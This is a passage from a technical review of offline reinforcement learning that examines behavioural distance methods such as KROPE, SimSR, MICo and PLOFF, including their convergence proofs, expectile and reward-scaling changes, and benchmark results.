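The procedure converges from every starting point only if all eigenvalues of $L$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value. KROPE's theorem guarantees this in three steps:

1. If the vectors satisfy the kernel equation, then $\Phi\Phi^\top = K + \gamma\,\Phi'\Phi'^\top$, where $K$ contains the reward similarities and has no negative eigenvalues.
2. Multiplying by $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$ on the left and by its transpose on the right gives $I - LL^\top/\gamma$ on one side and a matrix with no negative eigenvalues on the other.
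3. No eigenvalue of $L$ can therefore exceed $\sqrt{\gamma}$ in absolute value.

At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.995, so the remaining error at least halves every 138 rounds or so.

However, the procedure can converge to a wrong answer. Suppose the dataset contains a single pair, $x$, which earns 0 and leads to an unrecorded pair $y$. With γ = 0.9, let the encoder output 1.38 for $x$ and 1 for $y$. This satisfies the kernel equation, since 1.38² ≈ 1 + 0.9 × 1². Each round multiplies θ by 0.9/1.38 ≈ 0.65, so the estimated values of both pairs shrink to 0. If $y$ and every step after it earn 1, the true value of $x$ is 9.

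The theory makes the same coverage assumption as ROPE. The assumption excludes this case because it requires $y$ to appear in the data. The three steps of the proof work without it, since they use only the kernel equation for recorded pairs, but coverage is needed for the answer to be accurate.

Accuracy has other limits even with full coverage. If the environment or the policy is random, two pairs at KROPE distance zero can have different values, as with the reduced MICo distance. A second stability theorem requires each group of equivalent pairs to earn a different reward. Tasks with rare rewards would usually violate this requirement.

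### Results on 13 datasets

Pavse and colleagues compared KROPE with seven baselines on 13 datasets of 100,000 transitions each, nine in the style of D4RL and four from other simulated control tasks. They fed each method's vectors into least-squares policy evaluation and counted a method as diverged if its squared error was at least ten times the error from using a random policy's values. The table also gives the number of datasets on which the method's error was at most 0.1 times that random-policy error, after rounding.

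| Method | Datasets on which it diverged | Datasets with error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation features | 10 | 2 |
| BCRL with an exploration term | 7 | 0 |
| BCRL | 6 | 0 |
| BEER | 10 | 1 |
| DR3 | 4 | 1 |
| DBC | 12 | 0 |
| ROPE | 5 | 5 |
| KROPE | 3 | 7 |

BEER and DR3 add penalties meant to keep the features from becoming too alike. DR3 diverged almost as rarely as KROPE but was accurate on only one dataset, so in practice, too, stability did not guarantee accuracy. KROPE was stable on 10 of the 13 datasets and had the lowest or joint-lowest error on eight. On random HalfCheetah data it was stable, but its error was 1.0, no better than using the random policy's values.

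Coverage again seems to have mattered. KROPE reached an error of 0.1 or less on five of the seven datasets that included data from the evaluated policy, but on only two of the other six. These are small numbers, and there were exceptions in both directions. For example, KROPE was accurate on random Hopper data but diverged on medium-expert Walker data.

The comparison probably makes fitted Q-evaluation look worse than it is. When Pavse and colleagues used its network to estimate values directly, without a separate least-squares step, the estimates were reasonably accurate, and with some settings it outperformed KROPE. But KROPE worked across a wider range of settings, which matters because an offline user can't check which settings are best.

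### When does KROPE's own training diverge?

The stability theorem assumes that the encoder already satisfies the kernel equation. Training might never produce such an encoder, because the target changes as the encoder does. Pavse and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the three divergences.

They studied the problem in an environment with four states and a terminal state. One state has the estimated value $w$, and the next has $2w$, because the two share a weight. If the data consist mostly of this step, training raises $w$ to bring it closer to $2w$, but that raises $2w$ twice as much. Methods that learn values, such as fitted Q-evaluation, can diverge when the data contain too many of these bad transitions.

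KROPE trains on pairs of transitions. The researchers combined a dataset of mostly bad transitions with a second dataset, which they varied. When the second dataset was mostly good, KROPE's loss stayed under control, although fitted Q-evaluation still diverged. When both were mostly bad, KROPE diverged too. By their rough calculation, KROPE becomes likely to diverge when about two thirds of the data are bad, compared with half for fitted Q-evaluation.

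The two-thirds figure is only a rule of thumb because it treats all bad transitions as equally harmful. The experiment tested whether training converges, so it gives no evidence about distances to unseen states.

### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The poor results in control are for DBC, which also did badly in evaluation, diverging on 12 of 13 datasets. Yang and Nachum's comparison did not include ROPE and KROPE, which did well. Some of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences between the methods tested.

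Control is also harder than evaluation for a distance tied to one policy. In evaluation, the policy is known before training starts, so ROPE and KROPE can learn the distance for it. In Yang and Nachum's offline setting, the encoder was fully trained before the new policy existed, so DBC could learn only from the actions in the data. Unlike an evaluated policy, which stays the same, the new policy also changes during training and tends to move towards actions whose values the agent overestimates.

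The robots and dataset types overlapped, but coverage depends on the policy as well as the data. Medium-expert data contain many of the actions taken by the expert policy that ROPE evaluates. A policy that is still learning may choose actions found in neither half of the dataset.

The studies also measured success differently. Yang and Nachum measured the rewards that the final policies earned, and compared DBC with strong alternatives. The evaluation studies measured errors in estimated value, and often compared their methods with baselines that diverged. The robot experiments measured these errors only at the states where runs begin, so mistakes elsewhere counted only if they affected those estimates.

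Later work on control supports the view that standard behavioural objectives have trouble offline. Zang and colleagues proved that distances can be wrong even when the residual is zero, and they also report weak scores before they changed the loss.

### How much of a gain comes from the distance?

A behavioural method usually has several parts besides its distance loss, and any of them could be responsible for its results. Luo and colleagues' 2025 study of noisy control tasks is the largest attempt to separate their effects. The agents in that study collected their own data as they learned, so it is not an offline study.

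Luo and colleagues compared five behavioural methods with two baselines, DeepMDP and the standard control algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC). They used 20 tasks with physical measurements and 14 with camera images, and added various kinds of noise to create 370 task configurations. SimSR did best on most of the tasks with measurements, and a behavioural method called RAP did best on most of those with images. DBC came last overall, while the two baselines were competitive.

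On six of the tasks with measurements, they tested the effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread. A score of 1,000 is the maximum for each task, and the averages over the six tasks are:

| Method | Trains on a behavioural distance | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
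| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with a length limit | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Without layer normalisation, SimSR scored more than twice as high as DeepMDP. Adding it let DeepMDP catch up but did not improve SimSR, probably because SimSR already fixes the length of its vectors. Like DeepMDP, SimSR also trains its encoder to predict its own next vector, and it performed worse when Luo and colleagues removed this prediction. Most of SimSR's advantage therefore seems to come from normalisation and prediction rather than from its behavioural distance.

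They also trained a separate encoder on the distance loss alone while a SAC agent collected the data. To see how well it ignored noise, they calculated a denoising factor:

$$\text{DF} = \frac{N - P}{N + P}$$

$P$ is the average distance between two noisy observations of the same underlying state, and $N$ is the average distance between observations drawn at random. If $P$ is 1 and $N$ is 3, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder has $P = 0$ and a factor of 1. Encoders trained only on a distance loss filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its next vector. Adding the distance loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve the results.

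How far this carries over to fixed datasets is uncertain. Normalisation might have helped DeepMDP in Yang and Nachum's comparison if their encoder lacked it. Layer normalisation is unlikely to be enough for DBC, which diverged in KROPE's experiments even though all the networks used it.

The denoising factor is more relevant to novelty scoring than an agent's reward is, but it mostly measures how well an encoder avoids false alarms. It doesn't compare distances with their true values. Its averages also come from states the agent visits, so an encoder that ignored a rare warning light could still have a factor close to 1.

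### What an agent's reward can show about its distances

High reward is evidence that the encoder kept the information the policy needed. If the agent must turn left in one state and right in another, and reliably does so, the encoder must give the two states different vectors. But the policy network can work with almost any distance between those vectors. In the four-state environment from the beginning, the mine and the empty state are 10 apart. An encoder that placed them 0.1 apart would still let a policy network distinguish them and act correctly. If only the empty state were in the data, the mine's novelty score would be 0.1 instead of 10, and an agent with a threshold of 5 would treat the mine as familiar.

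Distances that are too large can also go unnoticed. If the encoder multiplied every distance by 100, a policy network could adjust its weights and earn the same reward, but almost every new state would exceed the novelty threshold.

Low reward is equally hard to interpret. In the earlier trapdoor example, the correct distance between the two rooms is zero under the behaviour policy, which never pulls the lever. An encoder that learned this distance perfectly would give both rooms the same vector, so a new policy that pulls levers could not learn to avoid the trapdoor. The new policy would earn little reward because the distance was correct only for the behaviour policy.

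## What does the expectile operator repair, and what does it leave?

Zang and colleagues proved in 2023 that wrong distances can have zero residual, and in the same paper they proposed two changes to offline training. The first is a new loss, based on a statistic called the expectile, which penalises a distance more for being too small than for being too large. The second rescales the rewards so that the distances fit the range the encoder can represent. Both changes improved the policies that agents learned from fixed datasets, but there is much less reason to think that the new loss solves the problem of missing transitions.

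### Expectiles

The ordinary mean of a set of numbers is the value $m$ that minimises the average squared deviation. An expectile minimises the same average with unequal weights. Deviations above $m$ get a weight of τ, and deviations below $m$ get a weight of 1 − τ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{x<m\}|\,(x-m)^2\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{x<m\}$ equals 1 if $x$ is below $m$ and 0 otherwise. *GEM*, a recent offline method that uses this loss, finds the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. At that point the weighted deviations on the two sides balance:

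$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(x-m,0)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(m-x,0)]$$

Take nine 0s and a single 10. At τ = 0.9, the expectile is 5. The 10 lies 5 above it and contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the nine 0s lie 5 below it and contribute 9 × 0.1 × 5 = 4.5. Other values of τ give:

| τ | Weight of a deviation above, relative to one below | Expectile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
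| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.06 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.17 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.91 |

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest number in the set. It never exceeds that number, so an expectile of recorded outcomes can't reveal an outcome larger than any in the data.

### In-sample learning of values

Researchers brought the expectile into offline reinforcement learning to improve on the behaviour policy. Value-learning methods often use the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. Some of those actions are absent from the data, and the maximum tends to select the ones whose values the network overestimates.

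Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with an upper expectile over recorded actions. Their method, IQL, trains two networks in turn and then derives a policy from them:

1. A state-value network $V(s)$ learns the τ-expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions recorded in $s$.
2. An action-value network $Q(s,a)$ learns the ordinary mean of $r + \gamma V(s')$.
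3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose $Q(s,a)$ is high compared with $V(s)$.

As τ approaches 1, the learned values provably approach the best that an agent can achieve with actions the behaviour policy might take. This is called in-sample learning because no step requires the value of an unseen action.

The two separate networks keep IQL from overvaluing actions that only occasionally turn out well. Suppose an action leads to a good state 10% of the time and nowhere otherwise. An upper expectile over individual outcomes would give this action a high value because of a few lucky transitions. IQL therefore averages over each action's random outcomes in the second step and applies the expectile only to the choice of action.

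Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the benefit in a small maze, with a dataset of one optimal run and 99 runs of random actions. A method that learned the behaviour policy's mean values produced a poor policy, because those values faded too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values. On six larger mazes, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to combine parts of different runs, IQL scored a total of 378, compared with 125 for a method that improves on the behaviour policy only once. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, the two methods' totals were almost equal, at 692 and 685.

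A high τ makes the optimisation harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the walking and running tasks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high setting lowered IQL's total score by 16.2% in its tests. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defaults to 0.7.

### From values to distances

Zang and colleagues applied the same loss to distances, which are value functions for pairs of states. Their version of SimSR trains on pairs of transitions as before, with three changes:

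1. Before training, rescale all recorded rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. When computing the target for a pair, multiply the reward gap by 1 − γ.
3. After subtracting the current distance from the target and squaring the difference, multiply the square by τ if the difference was positive or by 1 − τ if it was negative.

Suppose γ = 0.99, the rescaled rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, and the next states are 0.4 apart. The target is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.401. If the current states are 0.5 apart, their distance is 0.099 too large, and at τ = 0.6 the loss is 0.4 × 0.099² ≈ 0.0039. A distance that is too small by the same amount gives a loss of 0.0059. The encoder's own output for the next states supplies 0.396 of the 0.401, and 99% of any error in the distance between them passes into the target.

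For a table of distances $G$, the corresponding update is

$$G(s_i,s_j) \leftarrow G(s_i,s_j) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

where ε is the target minus the current distance, $w(\epsilon)$ is its weight of τ or 1 − τ, and α is the step size. The update rule printed in the main text has a minus sign, which would move each distance away from its target. The proof and the pseudocode are correct on this point.

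The pseudocode differs from the theory in how it handles random transitions. In the theory, the operator first averages over possible next states and then takes the expectile over actions. The pseudocode weights each sampled pair of transitions separately, and it has no second network like IQL's to average over next states.

The four-state environment has only one action, so the operator in the theory leaves the MICo distance between A and B at 3.78 for every τ. In sampled transitions, however, A and B lead to different states 42% of the time, which gives a target of 9, and to the same state 58% of the time, which gives 0. The expectile of these targets is 5.65 at τ = 0.7 and approaches 9 as τ approaches 1, which is the distance A and B would have if they always led to different states. This inflation doesn't affect the robot simulators in the experiments, because they are deterministic.

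### How distances change as τ rises

Zang and colleagues prove that a larger τ never makes a distance smaller. They also prove that, in a deterministic environment, the distance approaches a limit $G^*$ as τ approaches 1. For two state-action pairs it satisfies

$$G^*\big((s_i,a_i),(s_j,a_j)\big) = |r(s_i,a_i) - r(s_j,a_j)| + \gamma \max_{a_i',a_j'} G^*\big((s_i',a_i'),(s_j',a_j')\big)$$

where the maximum covers the actions that the behaviour policy might take in the two next states. The limiting distance between two states is the largest $G^*$ over such actions in both. It measures how far apart the rewards of two runs could get if each run were free to choose among these actions.

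This can repair one weakness of the fixed-policy metric. In the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, the fixed-policy metric put $s_1$ and $s_3$ at distance zero, although a step from $s_1$ earns either 0 or 1 and every step in $s_3$ earns ½. With the expectile, the distance $g$ between them satisfies

$$g = 0.5 + \gamma\tau g$$

At γ = 0.9, this gives a distance of 0.91 for τ = 0.5, because training compares individual rewards instead of averages. As τ approaches 1, the distance rises to 5. This is exactly the difference in value under a policy that always takes the action earning 0 in $s_1$, so the limit recovers a difference that averaging hid.

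The limit can also overstate distances. Two runs that both start in $s_1$ can take different actions on the first step, leaving one in $s_1$ and the other in $s_3$. The limiting distance from $s_1$ to itself is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than its distance to $s_3$. Two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper would likewise be far apart if the policy sometimes did something very good in them and sometimes something very bad. SimSR can't represent this limit because the cosine distance from a state to itself is always zero.

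How close a practical value of τ comes to the limit depends on how often the behaviour policy takes the revealing action. In the earlier example, two rooms differ only in a trapdoor. If falling through it creates a gap of 10 and the policy pulls the lever 1% of the time, the mean distance is 0.1. The distance rises to 0.15 at τ = 0.6, 0.23 at τ = 0.7, and only 5 at τ = 0.99. If the policy never pulls the lever, the distance is 0 at every τ.

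### Why not set τ close to 1?

Zang and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge for a fixed τ. Take any two tables of distances and apply one update to both. The largest difference between them shrinks by at least the factor

$$\gamma_\tau = 1 - 2\alpha(1-\gamma)\min(\tau,\,1-\tau)$$

Since the true solution doesn't change under the update, the error of any other table shrinks at this rate or faster. But as τ approaches 1, the factor does too, and the guarantee weakens. The next table uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and includes the distance between $s_1$ and $s_3$ for comparison:

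| τ | Distance between $s_1$ and $s_3$ | Factor $\gamma_\tau$ | Updates that guarantee half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.97 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 4.59 | 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.999 | 4.96 | 0.9999 | 6,931 |

Setting τ to 0.999 brings the distance within 1% of its limit of 5, but halving the error can then take nearly 7,000 updates. At γ = 0.99, every entry in the last column would be about ten times as large.

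Distances that are too large are corrected more slowly than those that are too small, because their correction has the smaller weight. Suppose all true distances are zero and the table starts with the same positive number for every pair. At τ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, halving that number takes 23 updates. Halving a negative number of the same size would take only 10. An untrained encoder that happens to place equivalent states far apart will therefore take longer to bring them together when τ is high.

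These figures apply to exact updates on a table that covers every pair. A neural network adjusts many distances at once and has no such guarantee.

### Reward scaling

The second change concerns the size of the distances. Suppose a recursion multiplies the reward gap by $c_r$ and the next distance by $c_k$. If rewards span a range $R$, no distance can exceed

$$\frac{c_r R}{1-c_k}$$

MICo and SimSR normally use $c_r = 1$ and $c_k = \gamma$. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible distance is 100 times the reward range, but a cosine distance can't exceed 2. If two states earn rewards that differ by 1 at every step, the encoder can place them, and their successors, at most 2 apart. At that distance, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, which the encoder can't reach.

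With many states the restriction is even tighter, because unit vectors can't all point in opposite directions and their average cosine distance over all pairs is at most 1. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong showed that, for deterministic transitions, the average behavioural distance under a policy is the average reward gap divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a cosine encoder can therefore match the true distances only if the average reward gap is at most 0.01.

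Zang and colleagues' remedy is to rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and set $c_r = 1 - \gamma$. No distance can then exceed 1, and the average distance equals the average reward gap, which is at most 0.5. They tested this with SimSR on HalfCheetah data that mixed expert and mediocre runs. Without the rescaling, the targets stayed above the learned distances throughout training. The vectors also had far fewer effective dimensions, a sign of feature collapse, and the number of effective dimensions became less stable as training went on.

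A smaller reward weight might seem to make value estimates less accurate. If one merges states whose vectors lie close together, Zang and colleagues bound the resulting error in value by

$$\frac{2\omega + \hat\Delta}{c_r(1-\gamma)}$$

Here ω is the radius of the merged groups and $\hat\Delta$ is the largest bisimulation error. They recommend the largest $c_r$ that the distance allows, which for SimSR is 1 − γ.

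At γ = 0.99 the denominator is then 0.0001. Even with ω = 0, a bisimulation error of 0.01 gives a bound of 100, which is the whole range of possible values for rewards between 0 and 1. A weight of $c_r = 1$ would lower the bound to 1, but only if the error stayed at 0.01 while the true distances became 100 times as large. If the error grew in proportion to the distances, the bound would stay at 100.

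Rescaling also relies on the recorded rewards. In the two-world example they are all 0, so their range is 0 and rescaling would divide by zero. Adding a small constant to the range would avoid this, but every reward gap would still be 0, and an encoder that maps all states to one vector would still fit perfectly. If an unseen state earned ten times the highest recorded reward, its distance to a recorded state could far exceed 1.

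MICo doesn't need the rescaling, because it uses the lengths of the vectors and has no fixed upper limit. Zang and colleagues found that the rescaling could make MICo perform much worse.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the expectile operator, later replaced the fixed weights on the reward gap and the next distance with 1 − $c$ and $c$, where $c$ is learned during training. They tested this together with a new definition of the reward gap and an encoder for state-action pairs, on nine control tasks with camera images. The original MICo and SimSR each scored below DrQ-v2, the same control algorithm without a behavioural loss, on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it on all nine.

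The agents in that study collected their own data, so the results don't show how a learned weight would work offline. Learning $c$ is also risky, because training moves it towards whatever value brings the target closer to the current distance. The residual can then fall because the definition of the distance has changed. If $c$ came close to 1, rewards would hardly count and a collapsed encoder would again fit well. In the experiments, $c$ rose throughout training on all nine tasks with the revised MICo, although it levelled off.

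### Results in control

Zang and colleagues first tested their changes on 12 D4RL datasets, with four levels of data quality for each of three simulated robots. They trained each encoder for 100,000 steps, froze it, then trained a policy on its output with TD3BC, an offline algorithm that rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded actions. They repeated each experiment ten times. SimSR used τ = 0.6 and MICo used τ = 0.7 on all datasets.

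They also tested both methods on eight datasets of camera images from two simulated tasks, running and walking. The changes they made to each method allow only a partial separation of their effects:

| Data | Method | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | SimSR | Reward scaling | From near failure on almost every dataset to about the level of TD3BC without an encoder |
| Physical measurements | SimSR with reward scaling | Expectile loss | A further improvement in final scores and learning speed |
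| Physical measurements | MICo | Expectile loss | Better scores on many datasets |
| Camera images | MICo | Expectile loss | Total score from 2,715 to 3,253 |
| Camera images | SimSR | Both | Total score from 3,507 to 4,043 |

For SimSR on physical measurements, reward scaling produced most of the gain. But this only made up for the damage done by the unscaled encoder, since TD3BC did about as well with the raw measurements. The expectile loss added the further gain that justified using an encoder. Zang and colleagues plotted these scores without listing them, so the size of that further gain is hard to state exactly.

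On camera images, the best of four other ways to train an encoder had a total score of 3,571. The improved SimSR beat that total and had the highest score on five of the eight datasets. The improved MICo still scored below two of the four alternatives.

These totals come from only three runs per dataset, and two of the totals contain small errors. The individual scores add up to 3,247 for the improved MICo, not the reported 3,253, and to 4,099 for the improved SimSR, not 4,043. Correcting them doesn't change the ranking. About half of MICo's gain came from a single dataset of mediocre attempts at the running task, where its score rose from 177 to 449.

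Zang and colleagues also varied τ from 0.3 to 0.7 on the 12 datasets of physical measurements. Scores improved gradually up to 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.7. These tests presumably used SimSR, since MICo used 0.7 in the main experiments. They suggest that the policy-learning algorithm's value estimates may explode at high τ. Slower convergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5 the number of updates guaranteed to halve the error rises only from 173 at τ = 0.6 to 231 at τ = 0.7.

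The sharp drop is a practical problem for an offline user. The researchers found that τ = 0.6 was best by running the finished policies in the simulator, which an offline user can't do. They acknowledge that the best τ may depend on the dataset and that searching for it could take a lot of computation.

Later studies do not independently test the expectile operator. None of the methods that Luo and colleagues compared used an expectile. Pavse and colleagues cite the work but did not include the operator among KROPE's seven baselines. Zhang and colleagues did not use it in their revised versions of MICo and SimSR.

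### Does the operator avoid out-of-sample estimates?

Better control scores do not show why the operator helps. Zang and colleagues argue that it brings in-sample learning to distances. In their account, the operator at τ = 1 considers only pairs of next states with recorded actions, so it avoids the wrong distances that can have zero residual when transitions are missing. Smaller values of τ are supposed to balance this against fitting the average target.

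However, value learning is in-sample because its targets use only recorded actions, not because of the expectile. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an ordinary squared loss with such targets also avoids unseen actions, and this is IQL with τ = 0.5. Raising τ lets IQL favour the better recorded actions. MICo and SimSR also need no unseen actions when they learn the distance for the behaviour policy from recorded transitions, whatever the value of τ.

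Distances remain a problem when no recorded transition starts from a next state. The formula for $G^*$ takes a maximum over actions in the next states, and the data then provide no actions to maximise over. IQL has the same gap, since its target includes $V(s')$ even when the data contain no action in $s'$. The published pseudocode doesn't check for such states. It encodes every recorded next state in the batch and uses the resulting distances as targets. In the tests on camera images, a learned dynamics model predicted the next vectors, so those targets depended even more on extrapolation.

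The expectile operator does not correct the encoder's wrong distance in the earlier dataset of two transitions. The pair has only one target, so its expectile is that target at every τ. The wrong distance already matched this target almost exactly, and the expectile loss only multiplies the squared difference by τ or 1 − τ. The loss therefore stays close to zero, as it was with the ordinary squared loss.

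In the robot datasets, too, states are continuous and almost never repeat, so each pair of states usually has a single target. An encoder flexible enough to match every target would reach zero loss at any value of τ. The value matters when the encoder must compromise between targets, for example because similar states were followed by different actions. The loss then favours errors that make distances too large. This could help control by preserving useful differences between states, but no experiment tested that explanation.

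A stricter method could leave out every pair whose next states lack a recorded successor, but it would then have to leave out the pair one step earlier too, because that pair depends on a distance that training no longer corrects. If no state occurs twice and every recording stops before its run ends, this continues until no pairs remain. Data alone can anchor the recursion only where runs truly end or return to recorded states.

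The operator adds no constraint for a state outside the data. In the corridor example, every update to the weight on the warning light was 0. Multiplying 0 by 0.6 or 0.7 still gives 0, so X is still wrongly judged familiar. In a deep network, changing τ can alter the vector for X through shared weights, but the loss doesn't determine whether X's distance to the recorded states becomes more accurate.

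Zang and colleagues also did not compare the bisimulation error with and without the operator, or use any of their distances to score novelty. Their theorem that distances grow with τ assumes exact updates for every pair, so it would not show how a novelty score changes. A trained encoder has no targets for pairs that include X, so raising τ could move X closer to its nearest recorded neighbour or further from it.

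## What happens when the learned distance itself judges novelty?

PLOFF, the offline algorithm that Dadashi and colleagues published in 2021, uses its learned distance to judge what is unfamiliar, whereas Zang and colleagues used theirs to train encoders. PLOFF learns a distance between state-action pairs from a dataset, then steers the policy away from actions far from that same dataset.

### How PLOFF learns its distance

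Take a deterministic environment in which the pair $(s_1,a_1)$ earns $r_1$ and leads to $s_1'$, and $(s_2,a_2)$ earns $r_2$ and leads to $s_2'$. PLOFF's distance is the solution of

$$d(s_1,a_1;s_2,a_2) = |r_1-r_2| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[d(s_1',u;\,s_2',u)\big]$$

where $u$ is a uniformly random action, the same in both next states. The distance adds up the reward gaps between two runs that differ in their first step and then follow the same random sequence of actions. Because the later actions match, every pair is at distance zero from itself, which is not true of MICo. Like Castro, Dadashi and colleagues avoided the maximum over actions, which is also hard to compute when actions are continuous.

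They prove that repeated updates converge, with the largest error shrinking by at least a factor of γ in each full round. When the updates use sampled transitions, the proof requires the strong coverage condition from earlier, that every combination of two state-action pairs keeps coming up. Each update changes only the distance for the sampled combination. If the table starts at zero, as Dadashi and colleagues suggest, a state-action pair missing from the data stays at distance zero from everything, so its novelty score is zero.

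For continuous states and actions, they replace the table with two networks. Φ maps a state-action pair to a vector, and Ψ maps a state alone to a vector. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For two recorded transitions, move $\|\Phi(s_1,a_1)-\Phi(s_2,a_2)\|$ towards $|r_1-r_2| + \gamma\,\|\Psi(s_1')-\Psi(s_2')\|$.
2. For two recorded states, move $\|\Psi(s_1)-\Psi(s_2)\|$ towards the average of $\|\Phi(s_1,u)-\Phi(s_2,u)\|$ over 256 random actions $u$.

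The problem of missing data arises in step 2, because a dataset of continuous measurements usually contains one action per state, and a random $u$ is almost never that action. Φ has no target of its own at $(s,u)$, so Ψ learns from Φ's extrapolations, which then affect the distances between recorded pairs through step 1. PLOFF relies on unseen actions for nearly every target, whereas Zang and colleagues could avoid them by learning the distance for the behaviour policy.

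### From distance to penalty

Computing an action's novelty score, $d_D(s,a)$, by searching every transition in the dataset would be slow, because there can be up to two million. Dadashi and colleagues therefore use Ψ to find the 50 nearest recorded states for each state in the dataset, and search only the transitions from those. A minimum over fewer candidates can't be smaller than the full minimum, so this shortcut may make some familiar actions look novel, but it can't make a novel action look familiar.

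The score enters training through a bonus that shrinks with distance:

$$b(s,a) = Q(s,a)\,e^{-\beta\,d_D(s,a)}$$

The policy learns to maximise $Q(s,a) + \alpha\, b(s,a)$, and the targets for $Q$ include a similar bonus. On simulated walking and running, the best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.5. With these settings, the quantity the policy maximises is six times an action's estimated value at distance 0, but only 1.4 times at distance 5.

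Suppose a recorded action has an estimated value of 10, and an unseen action has an estimated value of 12 but is actually worthless. If the learned distance of the unseen action is 5, the recorded action scores 60 and the unseen one 17, so the policy keeps to the recorded action. If the learned distance is 0, the unseen action scores 72 and the policy switches to it. Wrongly treating the unseen action as familiar therefore removes the protection against its overestimated value and also multiplies the overestimate by six.

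### A gridworld and a noise test

Dadashi and colleagues first examined the learned distances in a small gridworld with walls and one rewarding cell. The dataset held every transition that a learning agent made in 500 episodes of at most 50 steps. The learned distances reflected the layout of the walls, but the network tended to merge states far from the reward. They describe this merging as a limitation when rewards are rare.

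Some of this merging may be correct. Random actions from a cell far from the reward seldom reach it soon, so the true behavioural distances between such cells are also small. Dadashi and colleagues show only maps of the learned distances. A gridworld is small enough to compute the exact distances by iteration, and comparing the two would have shown how much of the merging came from the definition of the distance and how much from training.

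They then added random noise to recorded states or actions on the robot tasks and measured how far each altered pair lay from the original. The learned distance grew with the size of the noise. This rules out a complete collapse, but plain Euclidean distance would pass the same test, and so would an encoder that barely responds to an important input. The encoder in the corridor example had a weight of 10 on position and 0.1 on the warning light. If one added noise to both inputs, the distance would still grow steadily because of the position alone.

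A behavioural distance should also stay near zero when the noise changes nothing that affects reward, and rise sharply when a small change tips the robot over, so it shouldn't always grow with noise. Testing this would have required running the simulator from the altered states and comparing the rewards.

### The learned distance against plain Euclidean distance

The main test was control on D4RL, with 12 datasets of walking and running and 12 in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. Dadashi and colleagues compared PLOFF with an otherwise identical method that used Euclidean distance between the raw states and actions, and with the same control algorithm, TD3, without a bonus. The figure after each ± is the average standard deviation across ten runs on the same dataset.

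| Method | Walking and running | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 ± 3.0 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 47.0 ± 5.7 | 43.2 ± 4.3 |
| Learned distance (PLOFF) | 48.0 ± 5.4 | 45.0 ± 5.7 |

Staying close to the data clearly helped, but the choice of distance made little difference on average. The gap was 1.0 point for walking and running and 1.8 points for hand manipulation. The standard errors of these differences, calculated from the individual datasets, are about 1.0 and 1.1 points, so the first gap is about one standard error and the second is less than two. Both gaps are also much smaller than the spread between runs, but that spread overstates the uncertainty of an average over 120 runs.

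The hand-manipulation gap comes entirely from one dataset. On expert recordings of moving a ball, PLOFF scored 107.0 and the Euclidean version 77.3, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Across the other 11 hand datasets, the Euclidean version averaged 40.0 and PLOFF 39.4. PLOFF scored higher on seven of the 12 walking and running datasets, but on recordings from a hopping robot's early training it scored 33.5 and the Euclidean version 48.2.

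Euclidean distance works well on tasks like these but badly on camera images, which Dadashi and colleagues did not test. The scores are also a poor measure of the distance's accuracy. On the three datasets collected by random policies, the random actions in PLOFF's targets should be better represented than in the other datasets, yet its scores were only 1.7, 0.7 and 11.5. A policy gains little by staying close to random behaviour, however accurate the distance is.

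A different learned metric produced larger gains over a Euclidean one. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) trained an encoder and decoder to predict the next state. Their method, GELATO, measures the distance between two encoded vectors along the shortest path, where the length of each small step depends on how much it changes the decoder's prediction and uncertainty. The novelty score is the average distance to the five nearest recorded pairs. These path lengths led to better policies than straight-line distances on eight of nine robot datasets, and the advantage was clearer in driving simulations.

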